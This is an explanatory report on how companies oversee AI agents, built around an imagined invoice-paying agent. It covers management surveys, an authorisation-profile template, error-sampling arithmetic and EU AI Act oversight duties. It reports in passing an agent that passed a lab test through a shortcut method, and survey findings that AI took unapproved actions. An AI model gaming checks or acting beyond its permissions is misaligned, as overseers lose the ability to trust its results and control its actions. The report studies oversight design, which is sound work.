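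### How both findings can be true

A right to intervene can cost a company less than a legal duty to do so. Suppose the manufacturer's controller may cancel any payment and chooses to check the 15 most doubtful ones each day. At two minutes each and €30 an hour, that costs €15 a day. If a law required a person to check all 300 payments, the cost would be €300 a day, which would wipe out most of the agent's savings. A manager may also take a new law as a sign that AI is dangerous, or that a mistake could lead to a fine or a lawsuit.

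This explanation is plausible, but researchers have tested only parts of it. Dietvorst and colleagues showed that people are more likely to use an algorithm if they can adjust its output, and Cuéllar and colleagues showed that managers who are given information about AI rules are less inclined to adopt AI. Nobody has shown that expected costs or fear of liability caused that reduction, because the researchers did not ask managers how much they expected compliance to cost or how likely they thought they were to be sued.

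Some evidence suggests that perceived risk matters. Reading about existing law reduced managers' intent to use AI at least as much as reading about a new law, although the text on existing law described no new duty. Managers who already knew these laws had no new costs to consider and were only reminded that they could be liable. Other managers may have learned of real costs, so the evidence is not conclusive.

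Bad news can also reduce people's intent to use AI, even when it doesn't involve regulation. Merritt and colleagues' video about job losses lowered intent by 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations. The text on general regulation lowered it by about 0.2, though the two studies measured intent differently. Higher perceived risks statistically accounted for about as much of the video's effect as lower perceived benefits did. People may have responded to the regulation text partly because it was unsettling news.

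The evidence on cost is harder to interpret. Regulation mainly deterred firms with revenue below $10 million, which is consistent with compliance being a greater burden for small firms. But the proposed general law was aimed at firms with receipts of at least $50 million or personal data on more than a million consumers, so it would have exempted many of these smaller firms. Their managers may have reacted to costs their firms would not have had to pay.

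The findings could also differ because the experiments were set up differently. Dietvorst and colleagues offered individuals real money for accurate forecasts, while Cuéllar and colleagues asked managers about hypothetical plans for a whole business. A fairer comparison would present two groups of managers with the same power to stop an agent, described to one group as optional and to the other as legally required.

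Outside regulation can also require user control. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. According to *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025), the people who oversee a system should be able to understand its limits and interpret its output correctly. A compliance checklist might cover whether they have had adequate training and have a stop button. A company that buys such a system could gain a useful means of control but also have to train and assign staff, so the requirement could increase or reduce adoption overall.

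Who has to comply with a regulation may also matter. The manufacturer might be readier to buy an invoice agent if the developer must prove that it works before selling it, because the manufacturer might then have less to check. If the manufacturer must produce that proof itself, it might keep its clerks instead. The texts in Cuéllar and colleagues' experiment did not distinguish between these two cases.

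### The missing experiment with organisations

No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have randomly assigned organisations a review step, an audit, a certificate or a named accountable person and then measured whether they adopted AI. The belief that such arrangements make organisations more likely to adopt AI is therefore based on extrapolating from individuals, or on company surveys that cannot separate cause from effect.

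Two recent experiments come close to testing whether oversight makes people readier to use AI. One, *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (2026), gave firms different scenarios and asked how important it would be for a person to review AI's work critically. It received usable answers from 1,359 firms. It measured demand for review as an outcome and did not vary whether review was available, so it cannot show whether having a reviewer would make a firm readier to use AI.

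*Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) varied a form of oversight for individual workers. In its experiment, 450 freelancers categorised images with the help of AI recommendations, knowing that a human resources specialist would evaluate their performance. The best could win better-paid work. The specialist could see how much some freelancers, chosen at random, relied on the AI, but not how much the others did. The experiment found that concern about how they would look affected the freelancers' use of the AI. A company that introduces a review step may likewise reveal which employees rely on an agent, and this could change how much they use it even if the review makes the agent's work safer.

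## Company surveys on controls and how much agents are allowed to do

There are no experiments on organisations, so the evidence on whether better controls lead companies to trust agents with more comes mainly from surveys. The most relevant is from the accounting and consulting firm EY (2026), which worked with the research company Oxford Economics to survey 1,754 senior leaders in 25 countries. The survey ran in July and August, and EY published the results on 3 December. 148 respondents were government officials and the rest were top executives.

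All the organisations surveyed already used AI agents, so the survey can only compare users with different controls. It cannot show whether controls lead an organisation to start using agents.

### EY's "agentic chain of control"

EY uses this term for an organisation that reports being able to monitor most or all of its agents, detect their errors and recover from them. For the manufacturer's invoice agent, monitoring could mean a live list of proposed payments, detection could mean an alert when two payments have the same invoice number, and recovery could mean a tested way to get the second payment back. Only 6% of respondents, about 105 people, reported all three. EY did not assess whether the controls worked.

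| Answer | With chain of control | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Trusts agents to act without prior approval on financial transactions | 54% | 33% |
| Trusts agents to act without prior approval on regulatory filings | 46% | 24% |
| Names time or cost savings among agents' most valuable outcomes | 64% | 39% |
| Stopped every incorrect action before it took effect, if there were any | 77% | 62% |

Chance alone is unlikely to explain these gaps. If the sample were random, the true gap on financial transactions would probably be between 11 and 31 percentage points, even with only 105 people in the smaller group.

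The first two rows measure trust, though, not what agents are allowed to do. Across both groups, about 34% of leaders trust agents to handle financial transactions without prior approval, but only 21% say their organisation lets agents initiate such transactions at all. Access can also exceed trust. In a survey of 1,100 business and technology leaders by the IT services company Kyndryl, reported by CIO Dive, a quarter completely trusted their AI systems, but two-thirds had given AI autonomous read and write access to core systems. If both figures cover the same people, at least four in ten had given that access without complete trust.

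EY asked whether savings were among the most valuable outcomes, although its headline refers to "greater savings". A company that saved millions could leave savings off its list because it valued faster customer service more. Many companies have also never worked out what they save. EdexLive's *Indian firms embrace AI autonomy but struggle to prove financial gains* reports that 74% of Indian respondents to a survey by the technology consultancy Avanade said their organisation had yet to formally calculate its return on AI and have finance or senior leaders review it. Veja's *Sua empresa é tão avançada em IA quanto diz?* reports that 43% of Brazilian managers in the same survey said companies often class AI projects as successful when they deliver little value or nobody has measured the results.

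The last row partly follows from the definition, since an organisation must be able to detect errors to be in the first group. A company is also more likely to stop every error if it has few of them. One that catches 90% of its agents' incorrect actions has an 81% chance of stopping them all if there are two, and a 59% chance if there are five. However, a company with poor monitoring may not know about the errors that got through.

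The share of companies that report an incident depends heavily on what counts as one. EY found that 99% had experienced an agent issue or near miss in the past year, but this includes incorrect actions that the company blocked. The standards body BSI found in *Human by Design* (2026) that 75% of organisations had experienced an AI failure. Nearly half of respondents to a survey by OneTrust, which sells software for governing AI, reported that AI had taken an unapproved action, according to Help Net Security's *Your employees are already using AI tools you never approved*.

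Many of the 94% of organisations without a full chain of control still have some controls. Of all respondents, 52% monitor most or all of their agents live, and 65% can immediately halt an agent or revoke its access. Many of the 94% may therefore lack only one part of the chain. The comparison does not show which control matters, or whether a company with none would benefit from adding one.

### Why the gap need not come from the controls

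EY says its comparisons show correlation, not causation. Experience may explain why some companies have more controls and also let agents do more. A company that has run agents for three years has had time to build monitoring and to learn which payments it can safely hand over.

Companies may also add controls because they have given agents more autonomy. A company that lets agents pay suppliers has a strong reason to build alerts and a recovery process, whereas one that uses them only to summarise documents does not. Both companies would fit EY's pattern even if no company had ever given an agent more freedom because it had better controls.

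A third possibility is that confident leaders give favourable answers to every question, since the same person reported the organisation's controls and said how far they trusted its agents. Suppose a third of leaders are optimists, of whom 16% report a full chain of control and 58% trust agents with transactions. Among the rest, the figures are 1% and 22%, and controls make no difference to trust within either group. Overall, 6% of leaders would report a full chain of control. Of these, 54% would trust agents with transactions, compared with 33% of other leaders. These figures match EY's. The assumed difference between optimists and other leaders has to be very large to produce this match, so optimism is probably not the whole explanation, but experience could add to its effect in the same way.

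Other surveys give reasons to doubt leaders' confidence. AvePoint, which sells tools for governing data and AI, surveyed 750 people responsible for data or AI programmes. IDM's *One in Five Firms Blind to Unsanctioned AI Agents* reports that 72% of those who were "very confident" they could prevent unauthorised AI-related access to data had experienced such an incident in the past year, as had 62% of the "extremely confident". Some of these companies may simply be good at noticing incidents, but the figures still give little reason to rely on leaders' own assessments. Veja reports that in Avanade's survey, about 80% of Brazilian respondents said their own company presents itself as more advanced in AI than it is.

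Respondents' seniority may also affect their answers. ITPro's *Enterprises aren't quite sold on autonomous IT operations* reports that in a survey by Riverbed, which sells IT monitoring software, 42% of respondents were confident in their employer's governance and oversight of AI, but only 36% of technical specialists were. EY surveyed only senior leaders, who may know what their company's policy requires but not whether staff read the alerts.

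EY also has a commercial interest, because its member firms sell consulting and assurance services to companies that want better controls. A survey's sponsor decides how to define good controls and which comparisons to publicise, though EY's interest is no reason to think the answers are false. The definition greatly affects how many companies fall short. Economist Impact's *AI Irony* (2026), supported by the document-technology company Kyocera, found that 8% of organisations had enforceable frameworks for responsible AI. In OneTrust's survey, 17% chose the highest level of governance maturity, but only 5% said that coordination and accountability were defined throughout an AI system's life.

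Controls may still help, since people in experiments used a forecast more readily if they could adjust it. But those experiments are weak evidence of how large the effect would be in a company.

### Data that could separate the explanations

Researchers could follow the same companies for several years, recording when each introduced monitoring and when it let agents do more. Permissions should widen after monitoring begins if controls increase autonomy, and before it if autonomy prompts companies to build controls. Comparing each company with its own past would also account for lasting differences between companies, such as size or an optimistic culture, but not for the effect of a new technology director who introduces monitoring and widens permissions in the same year.

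A randomised trial could deal with that problem. A consultancy could recruit companies that want better monitoring and recovery tools, give the tools to a random half now and to the other half a year later, and compare what the two groups allow their agents to do just before the second group gets the tools. Researchers should measure this from the agents' permission settings and records of who approved what, because managers given new tools may say they trust agents more without changing anything.

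If 33% of companies would otherwise let agents make payments alone, such a trial would need about 370 companies in each half to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 43%. Randomising departments within a few big companies would be cheaper, but departments often share a policy on payments, so giving one department new tools could change the rules for all of them.

### Two surveys that seem to conflict

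Two surveys from autumn 2026 appear to disagree about how much freedom companies give AI. Riverbed found that 77% of companies hesitate to let AI make operational decisions without human approval, and 51% lack enough oversight of their agents' performance and reliability (Help Net Security, *Companies want autonomous IT operations but hesitate to let AI act alone*). In Avanade's survey, more than half of respondents said their team's AI acts without routine review or approval, and 87% said their organisation needs a better way to approve, monitor and control AI (Help Net Security, *87% say their AI controls need to work better*).

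| | Riverbed | Avanade |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 1,200 business decision-makers, IT leaders and technical specialists in seven countries | 3,600 business decision-makers in 11 markets, at companies with revenue above $500 million |
| Type of AI | AI in IT operations | Five types, including chatbots, process automation and generative tools |
| Subject of the question | Whether the organisation hesitates to let AI decide without approval | How independently the team's AI acts now |
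| Main result | 77% hesitate | 54% to 59% say it acts without routine review or approval, depending on the type |

*Australian firms see AI IT gains but still demand oversight* (Lagonsin, 2026) gives the details of Riverbed's sample. *79 PERCENT OF APAC FIRMS SAY AI SPENDING IS TOO INCREMENTAL* (Gadgets Magazine, 2026) gives the number of markets in Avanade's sample. The research agency Vanson Bourne conducted Avanade's interviews.

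The results are compatible because the questions were different. A company that lets a chatbot answer staff questions about passwords without anyone reading the replies, but hesitates to let an agent restart a payroll server, would count towards both figures. A company that hesitates to let an agent act may still allow it, although the headline of The Agile Brand Guide's *New Riverbed Global Survey Finds Agentic AI is Reshaping IT* (2026) describes the 77% as companies that "require" human approval.

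In Avanade's survey, 54% of respondents said generative AI acts without routine review or approval. That figure combines two different levels of freedom. EdexLive reports that 19% said it completes whole processes without routine human approval, which leaves about 35% who said it acts within defined rules. Another 29% said their organisation requires explicit approval before it acts. "Within defined rules" could describe an agent that pays any invoice matching an order or a tool that drafts replies from a fixed template. Some of the systems in the survey, such as ordinary process automation, may not be agents.

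Small changes in a question's wording or in who answers it can change survey results a lot. TeamViewer, which sells software for remote IT support, found that 61% of its respondents prefer AI to take no independent action, but that 99% of IT leaders would be comfortable delegating at least one task to it. Avanade's 87% does not show that existing controls are bad, because few managers would say that their controls could not be better.

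Both sponsors benefit from a gap between what companies want from AI and what they can control. Riverbed is adding a product for monitoring AI use and agents' behaviour, according to Help Net Security's *Riverbed introduces new Aternity tools for autonomous IT operations* (2026). Avanade sells a platform for deploying agents (Avanade, 2025).

Riverbed's results nevertheless suggest that companies also hesitate for reasons other than a lack of oversight. If 77% hesitate and 51% lack enough oversight, at least 26% hesitate without reporting that problem, which is more than half of the 49% who do not report it. Disappointing results do not explain much of the hesitation either. In Australia, 93% of respondents said AI in IT operations was meeting or exceeding its financial goals, as Lagonsin reports, yet 84% said their organisation was hesitant. Respondents most often named security and compliance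 as an obstacle to autonomous IT (55%), followed by disruption to operations (45%) and lack of trust in AI's decisions (39%), according to ITPro. Better monitoring might ease some of these worries, but a company may still want a person to approve a change that could take down its network.

Trends are also hard to establish. Gartner (2025) surveyed 360 IT application leaders in May and June 2025 and found that 15% were considering, piloting or deploying agents that need no human oversight. Avanade's figure of 19% a year later does not establish an increase, because its question was about generative AI that was already completing processes. The consultancy Capgemini reported that trust in fully autonomous agents fell from 43% to 27% in a year, according to FutureCIO's *Trust and human oversight to define the next era of agentic AI* (2025). Neither comparison shows whether companies have loosened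 their approval rules.

### Approval, withheld tasks and unchecked use side by side

The surveys establish that companies combine different responses to agents whose work they cannot easily judge. The clearest case is a 2025 study of IT operations by the research firm EMA, which found that 63% of organisations require human approval before acting on AI's recommendations, and 60% use autonomous AI for communications and for escalating problems. If both figures cover the same organisations, at least 23% do both. At these organisations, an agent might alert the right engineer by itself but need permission to carry out the repair.

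Approval is common but often incomplete. Dynatrace, which sells monitoring software, reports that people verify 69% of agents' decisions and that 45% of organisations struggle to define when an agent needs approval. The 69% figure does not measure how carefully people check. In EY's survey, 62% of leaders said that capable human judgement covers most or all of their agents, but only 23% said they apply it consistently to every agent.

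Companies also appear to keep their most important work away from agents. EY found that 83% use agents for lower-risk internal tasks such as searching documents and 60% for customer-facing tasks, but only 21% let them initiate financial transactions and 19% let them sign and execute contracts. *But is that real work?* (Kulp, 2025) describes a similar pattern in a survey of more than 600 technology leaders by Harvard Business Review and Workato, which sells software for connecting business systems. In that survey, 43% trusted agents only with routine operational tasks, and 6% fully trusted them with essential processes from start to finish.

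These figures don't measure how many tasks companies deliberately withhold from agents, because some companies may never have considered using an agent for them. Respondents to the Workato survey named concerns about cybersecurity and privacy (31%), output quality (23%) and business processes that were not ready for automation (22%) as obstacles. An oversight mechanism might help with the first two, but companies would still need to reorganise undocumented processes.

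Evidence of unchecked use is weaker, because managers often describe what they think other people do. In Avanade's survey, 45% of respondents believed that their staff use AI output without checking whether it is accurate or suitable. The software company Ivanti asked 1,500 IT professionals about their own experience, and 68% had seen AI make errors that could have affected operations, according to Help Net Security's *Most pros have seen AI hallucinations in IT operations*. This includes the 16% of respondents who said that some errors got through, about a quarter of those who had seen any. These figures exclude errors that nobody noticed.

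Strict approval rules may cause some unchecked use. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, interviewed 154 executives at 128 organisations and found that some teams stop asking for permission when a two-week experiment must wait a month for approval, according to Help Net Security's *AI tests the limits of enterprise security governance* (2026). In OneTrust's survey, 33% of respondents said employees had used unapproved AI tools because approved ones were not available quickly enough. Both findings concern permission to start using a tool, not approval of each action, so they do not show that removing approval prompts would lead employees to disclose agents they now hide.

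Slow approval also makes it harder to tell how cautious a company is. In OneTrust's survey, governance and review requirements slowed, paused or complicated agent projects more often than any other type of AI initiative. In AvePoint's survey, 86% of organisations had delayed deploying agents, but 21% could not tell whether their employees were using unsanctioned ones. If the manufacturer's finance director spent six months reviewing the invoice agent, the company would look cautious in a survey even if its clerks were already pasting invoices into an unapproved agent.

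## Designing oversight: authorisation rules and checking by sample

A company that lets an agent pay some invoices alone and leaves the rest to its staff has to decide which invoices the agent may pay, who may change that rule and what evidence would justify a change. In May 2026, the World Economic Forum and the consultancy Capgemini published a template for these decisions, the Agent Capability and Authorization Profile. A profile is a written record of what one agent may do in one workflow, so a manufacturer that used the same software for supplier invoices and staff expenses would need two profiles.

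### A profile for the invoice agent

The profile has seven sections. The right-hand column gives imaginary entries for the manufacturer's agent.

| Section | What the company records | Entry for the invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| A. Identity and scope | The agent's purpose, its limits and its owner | Matches and pays supplier invoices but never negotiates with suppliers. The head of accounts is the owner |
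| B. Operating context | The workflow, users, systems, data and jurisdictions | Reads orders, delivery notes and the ledger, and writes only to the payment queue |
| C. Authority and consequential events | What the agent may do alone, with approval or never | Alone: pay matching invoices up to €1,000. With approval: other payments. Never: change bank details |
| D. Controls and enforcement | The technical means of enforcing those limits | The payment system rejects anything above €1,000 without a person's approval |
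| E. Evaluation evidence and promotion gates | The tests the agent must pass before release, and before it gets more authority | No errors in 300 random payments before the limit rises to €2,000 |
| F. Monitoring, incidents and change log | What the agent did, what went wrong and what has changed | Documents opened for each payment, and the cause of each duplicate payment |
| G. Sign-offs and re-authorisation | Who approved the agent and when they must look again | The head of accounts and the finance director, every six months |

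The company works through the profile in three phases. It first writes down the agent's limits and classifies the risk, and both the owner and a person accountable for the risk must approve this draft. Engineers then build the controls and test the agent in a copy of the live system, with missing information, failing tools and simulated attacks. Staff also rehearse pausing the agent and undoing its work. Once the agent is live, the company monitors it, repeats the tests periodically and widens or narrows its authority according to the results.

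Section C includes a register of consequential events, which are actions with a significant legal, financial, security or similar effect. For each one, the company records the action, why it matters, whether anyone can reverse it, what check must come first, who approves it and where the approver can turn for help. One entry might be the first payment to a supplier's new bank account. The company can rarely recover that money, so a clerk must phone the supplier on a number already on file before the controller approves the payment.

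The World Economic Forum's playbook accepts fixed software rules in place of a human check, so the program that matches invoices to orders could check routine payments. People would then have fewer decisions to make, which should reduce approval fatigue. The playbook also limits what agents can do through other agents. For example, a purchasing agent that may only read the ledger cannot have the invoice agent make a payment.

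The register has a field for whether an action can be reversed but none for whether it can be evaluated. The manufacturer could satisfy the template by naming the controller as the approver for "consultancy, March", even if the controller cannot tell whether the consultancy took place. Elsewhere, the playbook recommends starting with work where people can see and agree on what a good result looks like. A field for the evidence the approver will have would apply the same test to each action.

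Under the profile, an agent could also change models without being re-authorised. The events that trigger re-authorisation include incidents, unexplained changes in behaviour, and changes to the agent's scope, tools, authority or risk level, but not a new underlying model. Someone must assess whether a new model calls for new evidence, but a busy owner could decide that it doesn't because the agent's permissions are the same.

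The World Economic Forum developed the profile through workshops, interviews and working-group meetings, and calls it an "early contribution". The playbook names no deployment that has used the profile. The framework "is intended to deliver" faster deployment, lower risk and clearer accountability, but no published trial appears to have tested whether it does. The nearest evidence is about single features. For example, Alvanakis Apostolou and colleagues considered a fixed list of permitted actions key to the adoption of one car-software system. Nobody has published how long a profile takes to complete either. For an agent that saves a few hours a month, completing seven sections and collecting several signatures might take more time than the agent saves. The playbook allows less detail for low-risk agents and advises companies to estimate the benefits first.

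### Separate approvals in German agencies

Engineers, risk staff and the agent's users all work on the profile, a single document that stays open after release. Many organisations instead send a project to separate departments for approval. Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner (2025) interviewed six officials at six German federal, state and municipal agencies for *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations*. Data protection, cybersecurity and accessibility each had their own unit or officer, often with the power to veto a project. Project teams consulted them at specific points, such as when a project started, used a new kind of data or added a feature. Oversight generally ended once a project had approval.

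Reviewing a project only when it changes suits software that behaves the same way until someone changes it. An agent can meet a new situation when nobody has changed the project, so nothing prompts a review. The agency could ask for a review whenever the agent does something unusual, but Schmitz and colleagues argue that agents would produce far too many such events for separate units to handle.

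Some officials said teams cut back their projects before showing them to the compliance units. An agency could therefore withhold tasks from AI without a compliance officer rejecting any, so a count of vetoes would understate how restrictive the process was. Officials who had worked in teams where compliance staff helped run the project reported more success and fewer difficulties.

The interviews are weak evidence about agents. All six officials had taken an AI course that Schmitz coordinated, and they described existing digital projects. The conclusion that one-off approvals fit agents poorly is reasonable, but it is an inference from how agents work.

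Schmitz and colleagues want the departments that use agents to take on much of the oversight, with some central coordination. This may be difficult, because officials they interviewed said that staff outside the digital units often had few digital skills and heavy workloads, and saw overseeing imperfect tools as a burden.

An authorisation profile might not solve this problem. It also relies on approvals and events that trigger a new review, so an agency could treat it as one more form to complete before launch. It improves on a one-off approval only if somebody reads the monitoring records in Section F and has the power to act on them.

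### What a reviewer needs

*The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), published by the research institute Data & Society, argues that organisations often make a person responsible for an agent without giving that person the means to supervise it. According to the paper, a reviewer needs to know what the agent can and cannot do, see what it is doing, control what it may do and intervene in time. Developers tend to provide ways to intervene, such as a pause button, but neglect the knowledge a person needs to decide when to use them. Employers may add the review to a full workload, or leave unclear whether the reviewer can stop the agent. The reviewer then takes the blame for failures they had little chance of preventing.

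An authorisation profile could require more signatures than the approver has time to give properly. Suppose 20 payments a day need the controller's approval, each takes three minutes to check, and the controller has 15 minutes a day for this. The controller can check five, and the other 15 will either wait, which annoys suppliers, or go out unchecked under the controller's name.

Checking an agent's work takes expertise as well as time, because an agent can reach an acceptable answer by a bad method. Passi and Singh observed a computational biology lab that was testing agents on the kind of work it does. In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. It should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged across the group, but it used one fly to represent them all. That fly happened to be close to the group's average, so the answer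 fell within the permitted margin and the agent passed. The researchers discovered the shortcut only when they examined how the agent had reached the result.

The invoice agent could similarly compare each invoice with the supplier's previous one instead of the delivery note. Hundreds of its payments could be correct while the supplier kept delivering the same quantity, but it would pay in full for the first short delivery.

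Checking the method can take much longer than checking the answer. Passi and Singh cite a test in which a system of five agents worked out which two American presidents' birthplaces lie farthest apart. The agents exchanged 90 messages totalling 7,230 words, which would take about half an hour to read. A company could not read a log that long for every invoice, but it could do so for a few of the invoices it samples.

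A well-chosen display can make checking quicker. In another of the lab's tasks, an agent had to label when a fly's leg was on the ground. The lead researcher first looked at a graph of the left and right legs. A walking fly alternates them, so a graph that did not alternate would immediately reveal a mistake. An equivalent for the invoice agent would be a screen showing the quantities ordered, delivered and billed side by side. Some errors would still not show up in such displays. For example, the fly labels could all be one video frame out because two programming languages number frames differently, and the graph would still look right.

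These cases come from one lab, where scientists were evaluating agents and had the expertise and a reason to look closely. They show that good supervision is demanding, but not how often reviewers in ordinary companies lack time or authority. Passi and Singh advise organisations to set aside time for oversight and to specify who can halt an agent, revoke its access, inspect its records or require it to redo work. They also recommend securing access to the vendor's records before anything goes wrong.

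### Estimating an error rate from a sample

Reviewers with limited time can check fewer outputs more carefully. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes real-time oversight, in which someone corrects individual outputs before they do harm, from systemic oversight, in which someone studies results across many tasks and changes the system. Per-action approval is real-time oversight, while sampled review, or checking a random share of an agent's outputs to estimate how often it errs, is systemic.

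Suppose the manufacturer's agent processes 10,000 invoices in about seven weeks. A thorough check takes three minutes, a minute more than a routine one, because the reviewer also records the result. Checking every invoice this thoroughly would take 500 hours, while checking a random sample of 300 would take 15.

If the agent gets a share p of invoices wrong, the chance that n random checks find no error is:

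(1 − p)ⁿ

If 1% of an agent's outputs contain errors, the chance of finding none in a random sample of 300 is 4.9%. A company that finds no errors in 300 such checks can therefore say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1%. For other sample sizes with no errors found, the upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of checks.

An error rate just below 1% would still mean nearly 100 faulty invoices among the 10,000, and checking a sample doesn't correct the errors outside it. The sample's error rate can, however, help the company decide whether to check every invoice. At €30 an hour, a three-minute check costs €1.50. If 1% of invoices are wrong and reviewers find every error, checking them all saves money only when the average error costs more than €150.

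Reviewers do not find every error, however. Suppose they catch 44%, slightly more than the 41% of planted errors that managers found in Wiles and colleagues' experiment. The upper limit then has to be divided by 0.44:

Upper limit on error rate ≈ 3 / (number of checks × share of errors caught)

| Invoices checked | Reviews of each | Hours | Share of errors a reviewer catches | Upper limit if nobody finds an error |
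|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 | 15 | 100% | 1.0% |
| 300 | 1 | 15 | 44% | 2.3% |
| 300 | 2 | 30 | 44% | 1.4% |
| 600 | 1 | 30 | 44% | 1.1% |
| 682 | 1 | 34 | 44% | 1.0% |

With less careful reviewers, the limit more than doubles, and about 682 checks are needed to bring it back to 1%. For the same 30 hours, checking 600 invoices once gives a tighter limit than checking 300 twice. The calculation for two reviews also assumes that the second reviewer is no more likely than usual to miss what the first one missed, which is optimistic if both read the same misleading document.

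The manufacturer can estimate the share of errors its reviewers catch by planting errors among the sampled invoices. If reviewers found 22 of 50 planted errors, the estimate would be 44%, but the true share could plausibly be from 31% to 58%. At 31%, the company would need more than 950 checks that found no errors to bring the upper limit on the error rate down to 1%. The World Economic Forum recommends running such exercises regularly.

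Under a rule like the one in the imaginary profile, which requires the agent to pass 300 checks without an error, an agent with a true error rate of 0.5% would pass only 22% of the time, even though it meets the 1% standard. The rule also rewards careless reviewing, because the same agent would pass 52% of the time if reviewers caught only 44% of errors. An owner who wants the agent to have more authority should therefore not choose the reviewers or check the sample. The company could also accept an occasional error and adjust the limit. One error in 300 checks by perfect reviewers gives an upper limit of about 1.6% on the error rate.

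### When a clean sample misleads

Sampling does not work if reviewers cannot judge the output. They may approve an invoice for "consultancy, March" because nothing about it looks wrong. If they catch close to none of the errors, no number of checks can show that the error rate is usefully low. The company may be able to check the outcome later, for example by asking the department after three months whether it received the advice. It could hold back part of the fee until then, which makes that part of the decision reversible. If even a late check is impossible, the company can give the task to staff instead of the agent. This improves the decision only if staff have evidence that the agent lacks, such as what a colleague learned by attending the consultant's meetings.

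Sampling is unlikely to catch rare but ruinous errors, even those that reviewers might recognise at once. If one payment in 10,000 sends €2 million to a fraudster, a random sample of 300 has a 3% chance of including it. Lowering the upper limit on the error rate to one in 10,000 would take 30,000 checks with no errors found, or 1,500 hours, even with perfect reviewers. It makes more sense to stop the agent from making such payments. The manufacturer can set a spending limit, require approval for first payments to new accounts and allow only its staff to change bank details. The spending limit should cover daily totals as well as single payments, because a fraudster could otherwise trick the agent into paying €20,000 in 20 payments of €1,000.

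The results of a sample also may not hold if the agent or the mix of invoices later changes. Suppose 2% of the manufacturer's invoices are in a foreign currency. A sample of 300 will contain about six of these, and six clean checks are consistent with an error rate on foreign invoices of up to 39%. If the agent gets 30% of foreign invoices wrong and makes no other mistakes, its overall error rate is 0.6%. If the company then opens a factory abroad and foreign invoices grow to 20% of the total, the overall rate rises to 6%, although the agent is no worse than before. The manufacturer can guard against this by sampling foreign invoices separately.

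When the company switches the agent to a new model, it needs to check a new sample, because the old results came from a different model. Until it has enough new checks, it can lower the spending limit, return to approving the riskier payments, or hold each payment for two days so that a clerk can still cancel it. The delay may cost the company some discounts for paying early.

Clustered errors are harder to reason about. A random sample from all 10,000 invoices still gives a valid limit on their average error rate, even if every error fell on the same day. But a reviewer who saves time by checking 300 invoices from one Tuesday learns mainly about the error rate on that day. If errors come in bursts, a clean sample from a quiet month is also weak evidence about the next month. For example, a large supplier might change its invoice layout, and the agent might misread all of that supplier's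 invoices from then on. The World Economic Forum warns that many of a company's agents may share a model, so one fault can affect them all at once. A daily spending limit contains the damage from a burst whatever the error rate, and the company could pause the agent automatically if payments to one supplier suddenly rise.

### Matching the check to the work

These cases suggest that a company should choose its checks according to how easily it can judge an action and whether it can undo it. The manufacturer might divide its invoices like this:

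| Action | Can a reviewer judge it? | Can the company undo it? | Oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay a regular supplier for 400 brackets | Yes, quickly | Usually | Matching software and sampled review |
| Make a first payment to a new bank account | Yes, with a phone call | Rarely | Approval before each payment |
| Pay a regular consultant's monthly fee | Only later | Partly, by adjusting later fees | Spending limit and a later check of the outcome |
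| Pay a large advance to an unknown consultant | No | No | Withhold the task from the agent |

An action is reversible in practice only if someone notices the error in time. The manufacturer should therefore count a payment as reversible only if it also has a way to find the mistake, such as comparing its ledger with the supplier's statement each month.

For actions that need approval, better evidence may help more than a second signature, which is why the phone call matters for a new bank account. Requiring approval for only a few actions should also give the controller more time for each.

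With this division, the manufacturer could check nine randomly chosen routine payments a day in 27 minutes, and perhaps approve 20 others in an hour. A clerk currently needs ten hours to check all 300. The saving depends on how many invoices are routine, and the finance director might still prefer to see every payment.

### What European law requires

For AI systems that the EU AI Act classes as high-risk, the law will settle part of this question. As the European Commission's *Article 14* sets out, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people in charge of oversight must be able to:

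- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for problems
- stay aware that they may come to rely on it too much
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override or reverse its output
- stop it safely

Article 14 requires oversight measures to be in proportion to the system's risks, its autonomy and the context in which it operates. It does not require a person to approve every action or specify how much of a system's work people should check. But when a system identifies someone from biometric data, two qualified people must separately confirm the identification before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. Article 14 covers much of what Passi and Singh say a reviewer needs, but it does not mention time to do the job.

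The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these duties in July 2026, partly because the technical standards meant to help companies comply were late. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as deciding who gets access to education. For AI in products that already fall under certain EU safety laws, they will apply from 2 August 2028. A system in use before the relevant date has to comply only if its design later changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

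*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that most AI agents count as AI systems under the Act but are not necessarily high-risk. It also argues that the Act's approach to oversight is poorly suited to systems that companies buy so that people do not have to supervise them closely. Paying suppliers does not appear to be among the high-risk uses, so the manufacturer can probably decide how to check its invoice agent.
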